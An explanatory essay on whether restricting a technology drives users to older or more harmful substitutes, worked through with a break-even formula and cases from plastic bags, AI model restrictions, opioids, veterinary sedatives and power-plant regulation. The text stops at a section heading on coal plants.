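# Whether restricting a technology pushes people toward worse, older substitutes

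## What the claim says and how to test it

A restriction on a technology is any ban, limit, licence condition or withdrawal, by a government or supplier, that makes the technology harder to get or use. Restrictions rarely remove the need that the technology served. Some users give up the activity, and others switch to a substitute. A common objection to restrictions is that these substitutes tend to be older, cruder or harder to control, so the restriction does less good than its supporters expect, or even does harm.

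Critics have raised this objection against drug laws, pollution rules and arms treaties, and more recently against limits on artificial intelligence. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on the governance of human-like AI, argues that restriction "produces displacement rather than prevention". It says that people who cannot get emotional conversation from a regulated chatbot move to role-play communities or to open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run.

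### The weak claim and the strong claim

The weak form of the claim is that some users switch to something worse. This is true of almost any restriction, and a handful of well-documented users is enough to establish it. The strong form is that switching leaves total harm higher than it would have been without the restriction. Testing the strong form requires knowing the displacement share, which is the fraction of the restricted use that moves to a substitute instead of stopping, and how much harm the substitute does. Together these give the offset, the share of the restriction's benefit lost to switching. An offset above 100 percent, called a backfire, means the restriction increased total harm.

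*Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988) is a lecture on how opponents of reform have argued since the French Revolution. In it, Hirschman called the strong claim the thesis of the perverse effect, meaning that the reform moves society "in the opposite direction" from the one reformers wanted. He distinguished it from the futility thesis, that the reform changes nothing that matters. On the scale used here, futility is an offset of roughly 100 percent and perversity is anything above it.

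Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but doubted that they are common. He argued that typically "some positive margin survives". Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers careless and so cause some accidents, but they are unlikely to raise total deaths. He reasoned that governments make policy in repeated small steps and can correct a measure that is going wrong. He argued from plausibility rather than from a count of cases, and his argument is weaker for a sudden ban on a new technology, where officials have little earlier experience to learn from.

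People often offer evidence for the weak claim as if it proved the strong one, partly because users who switch leave traces, such as sales or hospital records, while users who stop mostly leave none. Hirschman offered another explanation, that analysts who detect a perverse effect get to feel cleverer than everyone else. He had seen this habit in Colombia, where most local accounts held that a 1936 land reform had only led landowners to evict their tenants. After going through the historical record, he concluded that the law had done a fair amount of good.

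Plastic bags provide a case with numbers. Taylor (2019), in *Bag leakage*, measured what happened when Californian rules banned plastic carryout bags. Shoppers used 40 million pounds less plastic in carryout bags each year and bought 12 million pounds more of trash bags, since many had been lining their bins with the free ones. Counted in pounds of plastic, the offset is 30 percent. The same figures appear in Green Technology's *Plastic bag bans can backfire if consumers just use other plastics instead*, an article that Taylor wrote for general readers, and a 30 percent offset is a long way from a backfire. (A count in pounds of plastic leaves out paper bags, so the answer could differ on some other measure.)

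### Going back, keeping on and moving sideways

People who do not give up an activity when a tool is restricted can respond in three ways. They may go back to an older tool, as when some people who misused the painkiller OxyContin switched to heroin. They may keep an old tool longer, as when power companies kept old coal boilers because clean-air rules bound only new ones. Or they may switch to a different, often newer tool that the rule does not cover. When plastic bags were restricted, shoppers in California bought trash bags, and shops in Chicago replaced banned thin bags with thicker ones.

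Only going back to an older technology and keeping one already in use involve a legacy substitute, meaning one that is older than the restricted technology. Going back is easier for researchers to detect, because people usually have to buy the older tool or find a supplier, which leaves a record. People who keep an old machine buy nothing, so the only sign is that they don't replace it, and it may take years for anyone to notice.

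Whether people switch to a newer or an older substitute also affects the remedy. When they move sideways to a newer tool, a regulator can often widen the rule to cover it, although there may be little evidence yet on how harmful the tool is. The harm from old equipment is usually well known. The difficulty is grandfathering, the practice of exempting equipment already in use from a rule that binds new equipment, because widening the rule then means taking something away from people who already own it.

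### The break-even point

Suppose that each use of a technology does harm h1, and that a restriction puts an end to all of it. A share s of those uses moves to a substitute that does harm h2 per use, and the rest stop. For each original use, harm was h1 before the restriction and is s × h2 after it. The restriction therefore backfires only when

s × h2 > h1

and the offset is s × h2 divided by h1.

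If 40 percent of users switch to something twice as harmful, the offset is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, or 80 percent, so total harm still falls by 20 percent. For the restriction to break even, the substitute would have to be 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as harmful as the thing it replaced. The break-even figure is ten times if only 10 percent switch, and 1.25 times if 80 percent switch.

The bag figures fit this pattern. Taylor estimates that shoppers had reused 12 to 22 percent of carryout bags as trash bags. If one purchased trash bag replaced each of those, a 30 percent offset implies that a trash bag contains 1.4 to 2.5 times as much plastic as a carryout bag. That is plausible because trash bags are thicker.

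A common mistake in comparing harms is to ignore how much each technology is used. Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011), in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, treat total harm as harm per use multiplied by the extent of use, and criticise a prominent ranking of drugs for mixing the two. The ranking gave tobacco an overall score of 26 and the sedative GHB a score of 19, although Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. They add a point that applies well beyond drugs: "Users may choose between drugs, but societies choose between policies." Testing the claim therefore means comparing the world with the restriction to the world without it, rather than comparing the restricted technology with its substitute.

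The formula assumes that the restriction stops all use of the technology. If a share r of the use continues and does the same harm as before, the condition becomes s × h2 > (1 − r) × h1. With r at 30 percent and s at 40 percent, the break-even value of h2/h1 drops from 2.5 to 1.75, so a restriction backfires more easily when some use continues. The restriction may also make the remaining use more harmful. Caulkins and colleagues give the example of methamphetamine, which causes environmental damage when people make it in small, primitive laboratories, a problem that legal production would remove.

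The strong claim is most likely to hold when the restricted product is the less harmful option. E-cigarettes, which many smokers use in place of cigarettes, are the standard example. *Ethical considerations of e-cigarette use for tobacco harm reduction* includes a "risk/use equilibrium" curve, which shows that if one product is 90 percent less dangerous than another, ten times as many people must use it to produce the same number of deaths. By the same arithmetic, banning the safer product would cause more deaths than it prevents if more than 10 percent of its users switched to the more dangerous one. The 90 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement of e-cigarettes.

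But some users of the safer product would never have touched the more dangerous one, and for them a ban prevents harm without causing any switch. In *Harm Reduction*, Cawley and Dragone model this dispute. Advocates of safer substitutes stress the addicted people who can switch to them, while opponents worry that abstainers will start on the safer product and perhaps move on to the original. They derive conditions under which each side is right. Much depends on who the users are, because s in the formula is far higher for former smokers than for newcomers.

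A restriction also takes away the benefits people got from the restricted thing, entirely for those who stop and often partly for those who switch. In the earlier example, if the original causes 10 units of harm per use and the substitute causes 20, and 40 percent of users switch while the rest stop, harm falls from 10 to 8, a gain of 2. But if each original use was worth 3 to the user and each use of the substitute is worth 2, users lose 3 − (0.4 × 2) = 2.2. The restriction has not backfired, because total harm is lower, but people are slightly worse off on balance. Caulkins and colleagues complain that drug policy ignores such benefits for most substances, with alcohol as the obvious exception.

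### What "worse" means

Harm is seldom a single number, though the discussion so far treats it as one. A substitute can be worse because it is less precise, and so affects people or things its user did not mean to affect. It can be more dangerous, so that each use kills or injures more people. It can also be less controllable, meaning that a maker, operator or regulator is less able to monitor, correct or withdraw it once it is in use.

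A substitute can be worse in one of these respects and better in another. Caulkins and colleagues note that drugs also differ in how they are dangerous. Heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to the organs over time, while few people die of a nicotine overdose but smoking kills hundreds of thousands through lung cancer and heart disease. They recommend replacing a ranking with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one under the present law and one under the proposed law.

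In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by suspending them for everyone. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, thought the order might push customers toward open-weight models from China. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that its newest model was three to six months behind the best in capability, but it charged $3.48 for a million tokens of output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. Gordon puts a token at about a word and a half.

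Someone who fears that a very capable model will help attackers may consider a weaker substitute an improvement, though at a fourteenth of the price people may also use much more of it. The substitute will seem worse to someone who cares about being able to switch a model off, because neither the developer nor a government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The break-even formula still applies, but separately to each kind of harm, and the same restriction may increase one harm while reducing another. How much weight to give each harm depends on one's values.

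### Showing that the restriction caused the switch

People change tools for many reasons, including price, and a switch that follows a restriction may have already been under way. The same episode produced a clear example in eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, a report by the news agency AFP. Its main figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different AI models. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the platform fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June, but the order to Anthropic came only on June 12. Gordon found that Chinese models already held the top four places on the platform in the week of the order, and AFP also reports that users were moving to open models because closed ones were getting more expensive. The order may have sped up the shift, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

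A better test compares people affected by the restriction with people who were not. A natural experiment sometimes makes this possible. It is an outside event that changes conditions for some people and not others, so researchers can estimate its effect without running a trial. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Scotland, which set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol in 2018. England had no such policy, so researchers could compare trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries.

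The usual method for such comparisons is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose sales of an old tool rise by 30 percent in a region that bans the new one and by 20 percent in a neighbouring region that does not. The neighbour's increase serves as an estimate of how much sales would have risen without the ban, so the estimated effect of the ban is the remaining 10 percentage points.

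In the best-known application, described in *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), the economists Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania in February and November 1992. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 that April, and they used Pennsylvania to estimate what would have happened in New Jersey without the increase.

The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without the event. Researchers usually check whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand. That helps, but *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) warns that it is not proof, since two groups can move together for years and then diverge for an unrelated reason. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) relies on the same assumption in AI research. It applies the method to the 19 days without Fable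 5, comparing 297 of the model's users with 8,908 other developers.

A ban that applies to everyone leaves no unaffected group to compare against. If a ban covers only one region and people buy substitutes in the next, sales rise there instead, and a comparison between the two regions understates the switch. A study that covers only a few months will also miss owners who put off replacing old equipment. Where no good comparison exists, researchers have to rely on before-and-after figures, documents and users' accounts of why they switched, and should be less sure of the answer.

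Four questions apply to every case. What did people switch to, and was it older than the restricted technology? How much of the use that the restriction was meant to end moved to the substitute? Was the substitute worse, and in what respect? Did the restriction cause the switch, or would people have switched anyway?

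## What people took after an opioid was restricted

Opioids relieve pain and can cause dependence. Some, such as codeine and oxycodone, are medicines, while heroin is mostly sold illegally. Governments and manufacturers have restricted opioids many times, and death certificates, hospital files and pharmacy sales record much of what happened next. The outcomes differ sharply. After the maker of the painkiller OxyContin made it harder to misuse in 2010, heroin deaths in the United States rose enough to offset most or all of the lives the change saved. After Australia stopped the sale of codeine without a prescription in 2018, codeine poisonings fell by about half and researchers found no lasting move to other opioids.

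### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a brand of oxycodone that Purdue Pharma launched in 1996. Each pill releases a large dose over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed the original pill could get the whole dose at once by swallowing, snorting or injecting it. In April 2010 Purdue introduced a version that is hard to crush or dissolve, and in August it stopped shipping the old one to pharmacies. No new drug law required this, so it was a restriction by a supplier, though regulators had some influence. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, an analysis of industry documents, quotes Purdue officials who worried about the Food and Drug Administration's "increasingly risk conservative position".

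Patients who took the new OxyContin pills as prescribed got the same pain relief as before. People who misused the pills lost the fastest way of getting high, but they could still swallow several at once, and some learned to get past the protections against misuse by baking, freezing or soaking the pills. Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40 percent between 2010 and 2014.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, set out to measure what people took instead. The pill changed in every state at once, which left no unaffected state to serve as a comparison. They got round this by comparing states that the change affected a lot with states that it affected a little. A national survey had asked people whether they used OxyContin without a prescription, or only for the feeling it caused. Between 2004 and 2009 the share who had done so in the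 past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. If the new pill pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in places like Rhode Island. This is difference-in-differences with degrees of exposure in place of an affected and an unaffected group, and in its simplest form the model is

heroin deaths per 100,000 = state effect + year effect + d × earlier misuse + error

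The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the year effect accounts for nationwide changes. The model estimates a separate d for each year, where d is the number of extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people associated with each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse.

Before 2010, d was close to zero, and states with a lot of OxyContin misuse had neither more heroin deaths than other states nor faster growth in them. It began to climb in the year after the reformulation and kept climbing. By 2013 each percentage point of earlier misuse meant about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000. On that estimate the gap between Illinois and Rhode Island would be worth about 2.2 deaths per 100,000, at a time when heroin deaths were still rare. (The national rate in 2010 was 1.0.)

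The national heroin death rate doubled between 2010 and 2013. Alpert and colleagues estimate that it would have risen by only 21 percent without the reformulation, which would account for up to 80 percent of the increase. This estimate is less certain than their comparison between states, because it requires predicting what would have happened in a state with no OxyContin misuse, and no such state existed.

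Around 2010, Florida also closed many of its "pill mills", clinics that handed out opioids freely, other states set up databases to track prescriptions, and the country was coming out of a deep recession. Leaving Florida out of the data hardly changed the estimate, and neither did controlling for the databases or unemployment. Heroin prices were falling, but no faster in the states with the most OxyContin misuse. The most persuasive check compares OxyContin misuse with misuse of painkillers in general. A crackdown on all opioids should have raised heroin deaths wherever people misused any of them, but only OxyContin misuse predicted the rise. Some researchers have objected that heroin use was already growing before 2010. Alpert and colleagues agree that deaths had crept up since 2007, but a slow rise doesn't explain why the trend turned so abruptly in 2010, or why it turned most where people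 had misused OxyContin most.

We can't tell from death rates how many people switched, because the same rise in heroin deaths could come from a few people at very high risk or many people at lower risk. Admissions to drug treatment suggest that many switched. For each percentage point of earlier misuse, heroin admissions were up by about 51 per 100,000 in 2012, compared with 1.7 for heroin deaths. In a small survey of 153 OxyContin users, which Alpert and colleagues cite from earlier medical research, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70 percent of that third had gone to heroin. Only 3 percent said they had stopped misusing drugs.

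If both of those figures are shares of the whole sample, about 11 in 12 of the people who gave up OxyContin moved to something else. At that displacement share, the break-even formula implies that a substitute only about 9 percent more harmful would cancel the benefit. Heroin is probably much worse than that, because buyers don't know its strength or what the seller has mixed into it. But the survey covered people in treatment, who were probably more dependent than the average person misusing the drug, so the true share may have been lower.

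### Did the new pill save lives on balance?

Heroin is about a century older than OxyContin, so this is a clear case of people going back to an older and more dangerous drug. To know whether the restriction backfired, we also need the number of deaths it prevented.

The evidence that switching cancelled out the new pill's benefits is weaker. Alpert and colleagues found no statistically significant change in deaths from prescription opioids as a group, or in overdose deaths from all drugs together. Most of their models did show a fall in deaths involving only the type of opioid that includes oxycodone, which suggests that the new pill saved some lives. They concluded that switching had "completely unraveled the benefits". Their data fit that conclusion but don't establish it. Prescription opioid deaths were already rising faster in the high-misuse states before 2010, which makes a later change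 harder to detect. The margins of error are also wide enough to allow for a modest gain or a modest loss.

A separate team, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), reached much the same conclusion by a different method in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. They searched the monthly figures for the most likely break in the trend in heroin deaths and found it in the month after Purdue withdrew the old pill. None of the other seven opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a downturn like oxycodone's in that quarter, so a general crackdown is an unlikely cause. They then sorted the states into four groups by whether oxycodone use and heroin death rates before the change were above or below the median, using the heroin death rate as a measure of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, and most in the states that were high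 on both measures.

Prescription opioid deaths had been climbing quickly before August 2010 and were flat afterwards. When Evans and colleagues added prescription opioid and heroin deaths together, they found no fall in the total, and they describe the result as one-for-one substitution. That is an offset of about 100 percent, or futility in Hirschman's terms. The estimate counts prevented deaths by assuming that prescription opioid deaths would otherwise have kept rising at the earlier rate. If the rise would have slowed anyway, the reformulated pill prevented fewer deaths and the offset was larger.

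### The longer run

Both studies stop within about four years of the change, and it was reasonable to think the effects would improve with time. People who were already dependent might switch to heroin, but the new pill could also stop others from starting. Alpert raised this possibility in an American Economic Association article, saying the reformulation "might have potential future benefits down the road".

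Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, extended the comparison to 2017 and found that the link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept growing until 2016. From 2013, a similar link appeared with deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, which is much stronger than heroin and cheap to make. Cocaine deaths followed the same pattern, but only those in which the person had also taken a synthetic opioid. Powell and Pacula argue that the reformulation sent many new customers to illegal dealers, who met the demand by stretching heroin with fentanyl, and that fentanyl then spread to other drugs.

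Powell and Pacula estimate that the reformulation raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013, an increase of 14 percent, and by 11.6 per 100,000 in 2017, more than doubling it. If that is right, the restriction backfired badly. But the 2017 estimate implies that a change in one company's pill caused over half of all American overdose deaths that year. It also relies on an imaginary state with no OxyContin misuse, where overdose deaths fall steadily after 2010. Powell and Pacula accept that this decline may only result from extrapolating too far.

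It is also unclear whether the reformulation caused the fentanyl deaths. Fentanyl didn't reach every state at the same time. If it reached the states with the most OxyContin misuse first, for reasons unrelated to the pill, the method would still attribute those deaths to the reformulation. Powell and Pacula argue that fentanyl spread to where the demand was, which is plausible but harder to show than the initial switch to heroin. Even if they are right, much of the harm came from the spread of fentanyl, which nobody could have predicted from the properties of heroin in 2010.

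They also tested whether fewer people were starting to misuse opioids. If so, the link between earlier misuse and deaths should have weakened over time, but it strengthened. First-time treatment admissions for heroin, and for opioids as a whole, also rose more in the states most exposed to the change. This is reasonable evidence that new dependence had not fallen much by 2017. It isn't conclusive, because people can misuse opioids for years before seeking treatment, and someone first admitted in 2015 may have started on the old pill.

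### Fentanyl analogues and nitazenes

Scheduling a drug means placing it in one of several legal categories, each with its own rules about who may make, prescribe, sell or possess it. In the United States, the rules are strictest for Schedule I, which covers drugs with no accepted medical use, and loosest for Schedule V. In Australia, higher numbers mean stricter rules, so a Schedule 4 medicine needs a prescription and a Schedule 2 medicine does not. *Opioid deprescribing* (Langford and Chiu, 2025) calls moving a drug into a stricter category "up-scheduling".

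Schedules traditionally list drugs one by one, so illegal chemists can evade them by slightly altering a listed molecule to make an analogue, a close chemical relative that has similar effects but isn't on the list. Fentanyl has many possible analogues, so the United States banned the whole class in February 2018, and China did the same in May 2019.

The next synthetic opioids to spread, the nitazenes, came from a different chemical family. A Swiss company first made them in the late 1950s while looking for a safer painkiller than morphine. They were extremely potent, and no regulator ever approved one as a medicine. Pergolizzi, Raffa and colleagues (2023), in *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, suggest that as governments scheduled more fentanyl analogues, illegal chemists searched old pharmacology papers for something else to make. Scully, Castle and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Nitazenes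 (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, report that by 2023 nitazenes made up 43 percent of newly detected synthetic opioids worldwide. By laboratory estimates, nitazenes range from weaker than fentanyl to about 40 times as potent.

The bans appear to have revived an abandoned technology, but the main evidence for this is timing. Scully and colleagues say only that other research associates the class-wide bans with the arrival of the new drugs. Because the market for these chemicals is international, there is no obvious group of unaffected countries to compare against, and nobody has made a comparison for nitazenes like the one Alpert and colleagues made for heroin. The dates also don't fit perfectly. A Canadian laboratory found isotonitazene, a nitazene, in a toxicology sample in March 2019, two months before China's ban took effect, though the American ban or preparation for the Chinese one could still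 explain its appearance.

The history of isotonitazene itself is a little more informative. The United States scheduled it in August 2020 after dozens of poisonings and deaths there and in Europe. Its use then dropped sharply, and poisonings with a close relative, metonitazene, began to appear in November. The speed of the drop suggests that scheduling caused it. It is less clear that scheduling brought in the replacement, because metonitazene was already on the market in the first half of 2020, according to Pergolizzi and colleagues. Sellers may have had the next product ready and moved to it sooner.

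Dates of first detection are also unreliable, since laboratories only find the drugs they look for. A drug that seems to appear just after a ban may have been in use before it. Scully and colleagues found 23 deaths involving nitazenes between 2021 and 2025 in coroners' cases in the Australian state of Victoria. One of those people, who died in 2024, had taken a nitazene that the laboratory only added to its specialised test for new drugs in September 2025. Researchers detected it when they re-examined old samples.

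The nitazenes are only partly an old technology. Many of the versions now on sale do not appear in the 1950s patents, which means that chemists developed new molecules from the old research. Nitazenes are harder to control than the drugs they replaced. Fentanyl test strips don't detect them, many laboratories can't test for them, and doctors have little experience of treating nitazene overdoses. Buyers often don't know they are taking them. Investigators have found nitazenes in fake tablets sold as hydromorphone, a common prescription opioid.

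OxyContin users decided to switch drugs themselves, but with nitazenes, manufacturers and dealers largely made that decision, so asking users why they changed drugs would reveal little about whether a ban caused the change.

### Xylazine and medetomidine in Philadelphia

Sellers of illegal fentanyl often mix it with a sedative, which makes the effects last longer. In Philadelphia the usual sedative was xylazine, a veterinary drug. The Philadelphia Department of Public Health (2025) found xylazine in nearly all the fentanyl it tested in 2023. Xylazine causes severe wounds in which the skin and the tissue beneath it die. Pennsylvania placed xylazine in Schedule III by a temporary order in 2023 and permanently by a law in 2024.

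Within about a year another veterinary sedative, medetomidine, had almost entirely replaced xylazine. *'The next coming nightmare' arrives*, a report by the local news site LehighValleyNews.com, gives figures from PA Groundhogs, an organisation that tests street drugs in Pennsylvania. Among samples sold as fentanyl, the share containing xylazine fell from 96 percent in early 2024 to 10 percent in the second quarter of 2025, while the share containing medetomidine rose from zero to 95 percent.

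Doctors soon saw patients who had taken fentanyl and had withdrawal symptoms that the usual medicines didn't relieve. *Notes from the Field*, a report by Huo, London and colleagues for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes 165 such patients whom three Philadelphia health systems treated between September 2024 and January 2025. Their symptoms included vomiting, a racing heart and dangerously high blood pressure. Of these patients, 150 needed intensive care and 39 needed a breathing tube. Most improved on dexmedetomidine, a hospital sedative that is chemically almost the same as medetomidine. Only one of the three health systems could test for medetomidine, and all 55 of its patients were positive.

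These figures show how severe the syndrome can be, but not how common it is. Doctors listed patients because they were seriously ill and weren't responding to treatment, so the figures don't mean that nine in ten people who go through medetomidine withdrawal need intensive care.

The city's emergency department records cover many more people, and they show that the substitute caused fewer wounds but more withdrawal. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, visits for drug-related wounds fell by about 215, or 49 percent, from a peak of 440. Visits for withdrawal rose by about 1,160, or 134 percent, from 861 to 2,019. These counts give only a rough idea of whether the substitute was worse overall, because a wound that may lead to an amputation counts the same as a few days of withdrawal. Withdrawal visits had also doubled in the four years before medetomidine arrived,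 so some of the later increase may be part of that trend.

PA Groundhogs and two other groups that work with drug users think the law caused the switch. In a 2025 joint statement quoted in *'The next coming nightmare' arrives*, they said that whenever a state schedules a drug, new and often more dangerous ones take its place. The timing supports this view less than it first appears to. The Drug Enforcement Administration dates medetomidine's arrival in the United States to 2021, and Christopher Moraff, who founded PA Groundhogs, says it had been in Pennsylvania since at least 2022. His team found the big surge just before the 2024 law came into force. Dealers could have been reacting to the temporary order or preparing for the permanent law, but a drug that was already spreading might have taken over without either.

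Dealers also had a commercial reason to switch. Chinese suppliers sell both sedatives for between $10 and $300 a kilogram, but the health department estimates that medetomidine is 100 to 200 times as potent as xylazine. A dealer could therefore get roughly a hundred times as many doses for about the same price, which was a good reason to switch even without the law. Researchers would need to compare Pennsylvania with states that had similar drug markets but left xylazine unscheduled to separate the two explanations. Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that the law may have sped up a change that was already under way.

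In May 2025 a state senator, Michele Brooks, announced a plan to put medetomidine in Schedule III as well. The three groups replied that a ban could again bring in something worse. They also warned that if a ban did remove medetomidine from the supply, thousands of dependent people might go into withdrawal at about the same time, with hospitals unprepared for them.

### Codeine in Australia

Codeine is a fairly weak opioid. Until 2018 Australians could buy low-dose codeine tablets, usually combined with paracetamol or ibuprofen, from a pharmacist without a prescription. Deaths linked to codeine had risen from 3.5 per million people in 2000 to 8.7 per million in 2009, and some heavy users were damaging their kidneys or stomachs with the other ingredients. The government announced in December 2016 that all codeine would need a prescription, and the rule came into force in February 2018.

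Critics feared that patients might crowd into doctors' surgeries, ask for stronger opioids, or take unsafe amounts of ordinary painkillers. *The impact of codeine rescheduling on non-opioid analgesic use* (Maher, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the early results. Purchases of low-dose codeine fell by 87 percent, calls about codeine to the poisons centre in New South Wales fell by half, and hospital visits for codeine poisoning fell by 53 percent. Prescriptions for codeine and other opioids stayed roughly level. Poisonings probably fell by less than sales because the stronger codeine products had always needed a prescription and remained available.

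*Impact of codeine rescheduling on prescribing of codeine and other opioids* (Cangadis‐Douglass, Xia and colleagues, 2024) examined records from 464 general practices in Victoria for two years on either side of the change. In the first month, the number of patients prescribed codeine rose by 76 for every 10,000 patients, presumably because people who used to buy it themselves now needed a prescription. Over the next two years, the rate returned to its earlier level. Prescribing of other opioids did not change, either immediately or later. The study had no unaffected region for comparison, but a large move to stronger prescribed opioids would have been hard to miss with that much data.

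The one warning sign was a rise in sales of paracetamol and ibuprofen. To check whether people were taking more of these drugs, Maher and colleagues followed 260 adults who had used codeine at least a few times a week. Participants kept a diary of every painkiller they took for a week before the change and at three points after it. A year later, their average daily dose of paracetamol had dropped from 1,754 to 1,024 milligrams, and of ibuprofen from 305 to 161. This is probably because the codeine tablets had contained these drugs, and people who gave up the tablets didn't take enough of them separately to replace that amount. An earlier study of the same group found that they were also taking less codeine and that their pain had, if anything, eased very slightly.

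A third of the participants had dropped out by the end, and the study excluded anyone in treatment for codeine dependence, who would have been the most likely to look for another opioid. Neither study measured heroin use. Still, prescriptions, diaries and the early reports of harm showed little sign of people moving to something more dangerous, which would be surprising if many had, so the offset appears to have been small.

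### Hydrocodone in the United States

Hydrocodone is a stronger opioid than codeine and was for years one of the most widely prescribed drugs in the United States. In October 2014 the government moved its common combination products from Schedule III to Schedule II, which among other things stopped doctors from authorising refills. Langford and Chiu describe a review of the studies that followed, which found that hydrocodone prescribing fell and prescribing of other opioids rose, mostly codeine and to a lesser extent tramadol, which the government had also restricted that year. The switching varied from place to place, and the reviewers couldn't establish how it came about.

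American doctors did replace hydrocodone, partly with codeine, which Australia was about to restrict. Codeine is older than hydrocodone, which makes it a legacy substitute, but it is also weaker. Patients who switched to it may well have been safer, though perhaps with less pain relief. The switch offset some of the reduction in opioid use, but not necessarily much of the reduction in harm.

Australia's experience may not be typical. Maher and colleagues also cite a worldwide review of up-scheduling, which found that stricter rules can reduce use of the restricted drug but that use of other substances often increased. The review supports the weak claim about substitutes, but it doesn't show that the increases were usually large enough to cancel the benefit.

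### Why the outcomes differed

Dependence is the most obvious difference between the people in these cases. Someone who takes codeine for a headache can put up with the headache, take paracetamol or see a doctor, but someone who is physically dependent on an opioid becomes ill without it and will go to much more trouble and take more risks to replace it. Most people who crushed OxyContin to inject or snort it were probably dependent, and so were the patients in Philadelphia. Australia had dependent codeine users too, but they were a small part of a very large market. In 2017 about 4 percent of Australians in drug treatment for opioid dependence named codeine as their main problem.

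To switch drugs, dependent users also need access to a substitute. The best evidence for this comes from Evans and colleagues' comparison of four groups of states. The pill changed in the same way everywhere, but heroin deaths rose most where both opioid use and access to heroin had been high. This suggests that the same restriction can do more harm in one place than another because of what is already sold there. In Philadelphia, the supply was illegal from the start. Dealers were already selling fentanyl, and to change the sedative they mixed with it, they ordered a different powder from the same kind of supplier. By contrast, someone who used to buy codeine at a suburban pharmacy would have had to find a dealer for the first time.

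Legal alternatives make people less likely to turn to worse substitutes. Australians who needed codeine could still get it from a doctor, and the first month's jump in prescriptions suggests that many did. They also had 14 months' warning, during which the government and professional bodies ran education campaigns. American hydrocodone patients could move to codeine or tramadol. Pain patients on OxyContin could take the new pill, but people who wanted the rush from a crushed pill had no legal substitute. Langford and Chiu report a similar problem with other American policies. Research has linked the prescription databases to more heroin overdoses, and some doctors who misread official guidance cut patients off abruptly, after which suicide and illegal opioid use increased.

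These three conditions usually occur together, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. Codeine buyers were less dependent, further from illegal dealers and better supplied with alternatives. The drugs also differed in strength. Only the comparison between American states holds the restriction constant while the conditions vary, and even there heavy opioid use and easy access to heroin often occurred together.

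Alpert and colleagues suggest treating dependence, for instance with methadone, so that fewer people need a substitute. They also suggest broadening restrictions to cover the likely substitutes as well as the original drug. The class-wide bans on fentanyl analogues did this, banning thousands of possible drugs at once. But they did not cover nitazenes, and instructions for making those had been in the scientific literature for 60 years.

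## Rules for new power plants, cars and AI systems that exempt old ones

Rules that exempt old equipment let power companies and drivers keep what they have, whereas opioid users who lost one drug had to find another. Studies of power plants and cars suggest that people do keep old machines longer under these rules. The resulting loss is usually smaller than the rule's benefit, although by one calculation an American car standard would increase some kinds of pollution for its first few years.

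### How a rule for new equipment keeps old equipment running

Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains the effect with a simple model of machines that wear out. A machine costs more to maintain each year, and its owner retires it when a year's maintenance costs as much as the machine earns. An investor will buy a new machine only if its earnings over its whole life, after maintenance, cover the purchase price. Leaving out interest, the two conditions are

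C(T) = R

sum of R − C(t) from age 0 to age T = M

where R is what the machine earns each year, C(t) is the cost of maintaining it at age t, T is the age at which the owner retires it, and M is its price when new.

Suppose a new power plant costs $200 million to build, and its yearly maintenance starts at nothing and rises by $1 million a year. If the plant earns $20 million a year, its owner just recovers the building cost over 20 years, then closes it because maintenance would exceed earnings. Now a rule requires every new plant to have a $42 million filter. Nobody will build a plant that earns only $20 million a year, so capacity becomes scarce and electricity prices rise until a plant earns $22 million a year, enough to make new plants worth building again. An old plant without a filter also earns $22 million a year, so its owner now keeps it for 22 years instead of 20.

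Filters also cost money to run, so a company that owns both new and old plants has a reason to run the old ones for more hours. Stavins cites a 1993 study by Stanton that found American power companies doing this.

These extra years and hours don't necessarily mean more pollution than before the rule. If new plants would have been as dirty as old ones without the rule, keeping an old plant only delays the improvement. Total pollution can rise only if new plants were getting cleaner anyway, because the rule then delays progress that would have happened without it. Stavins thinks this is usually the case. In theory the increase is temporary, since old machines eventually wear out, but for power plants and buildings that can take decades.

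Lawmakers have understandable reasons for exempting old equipment. Building pollution controls into a new plant usually costs less than adding them later, and changing the rules for people who have already invested seems unfair. Exemptions are also easier politically, because existing firms benefit when a rule makes entering the market more expensive for competitors, and legislators can place the cost on factories that nobody has built yet. In the 1960s, Californian car owners successfully fought a requirement to fit pollution controls to the cars they already had, while people who would buy a new car some years later were much less likely to organise.

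### Coal plants

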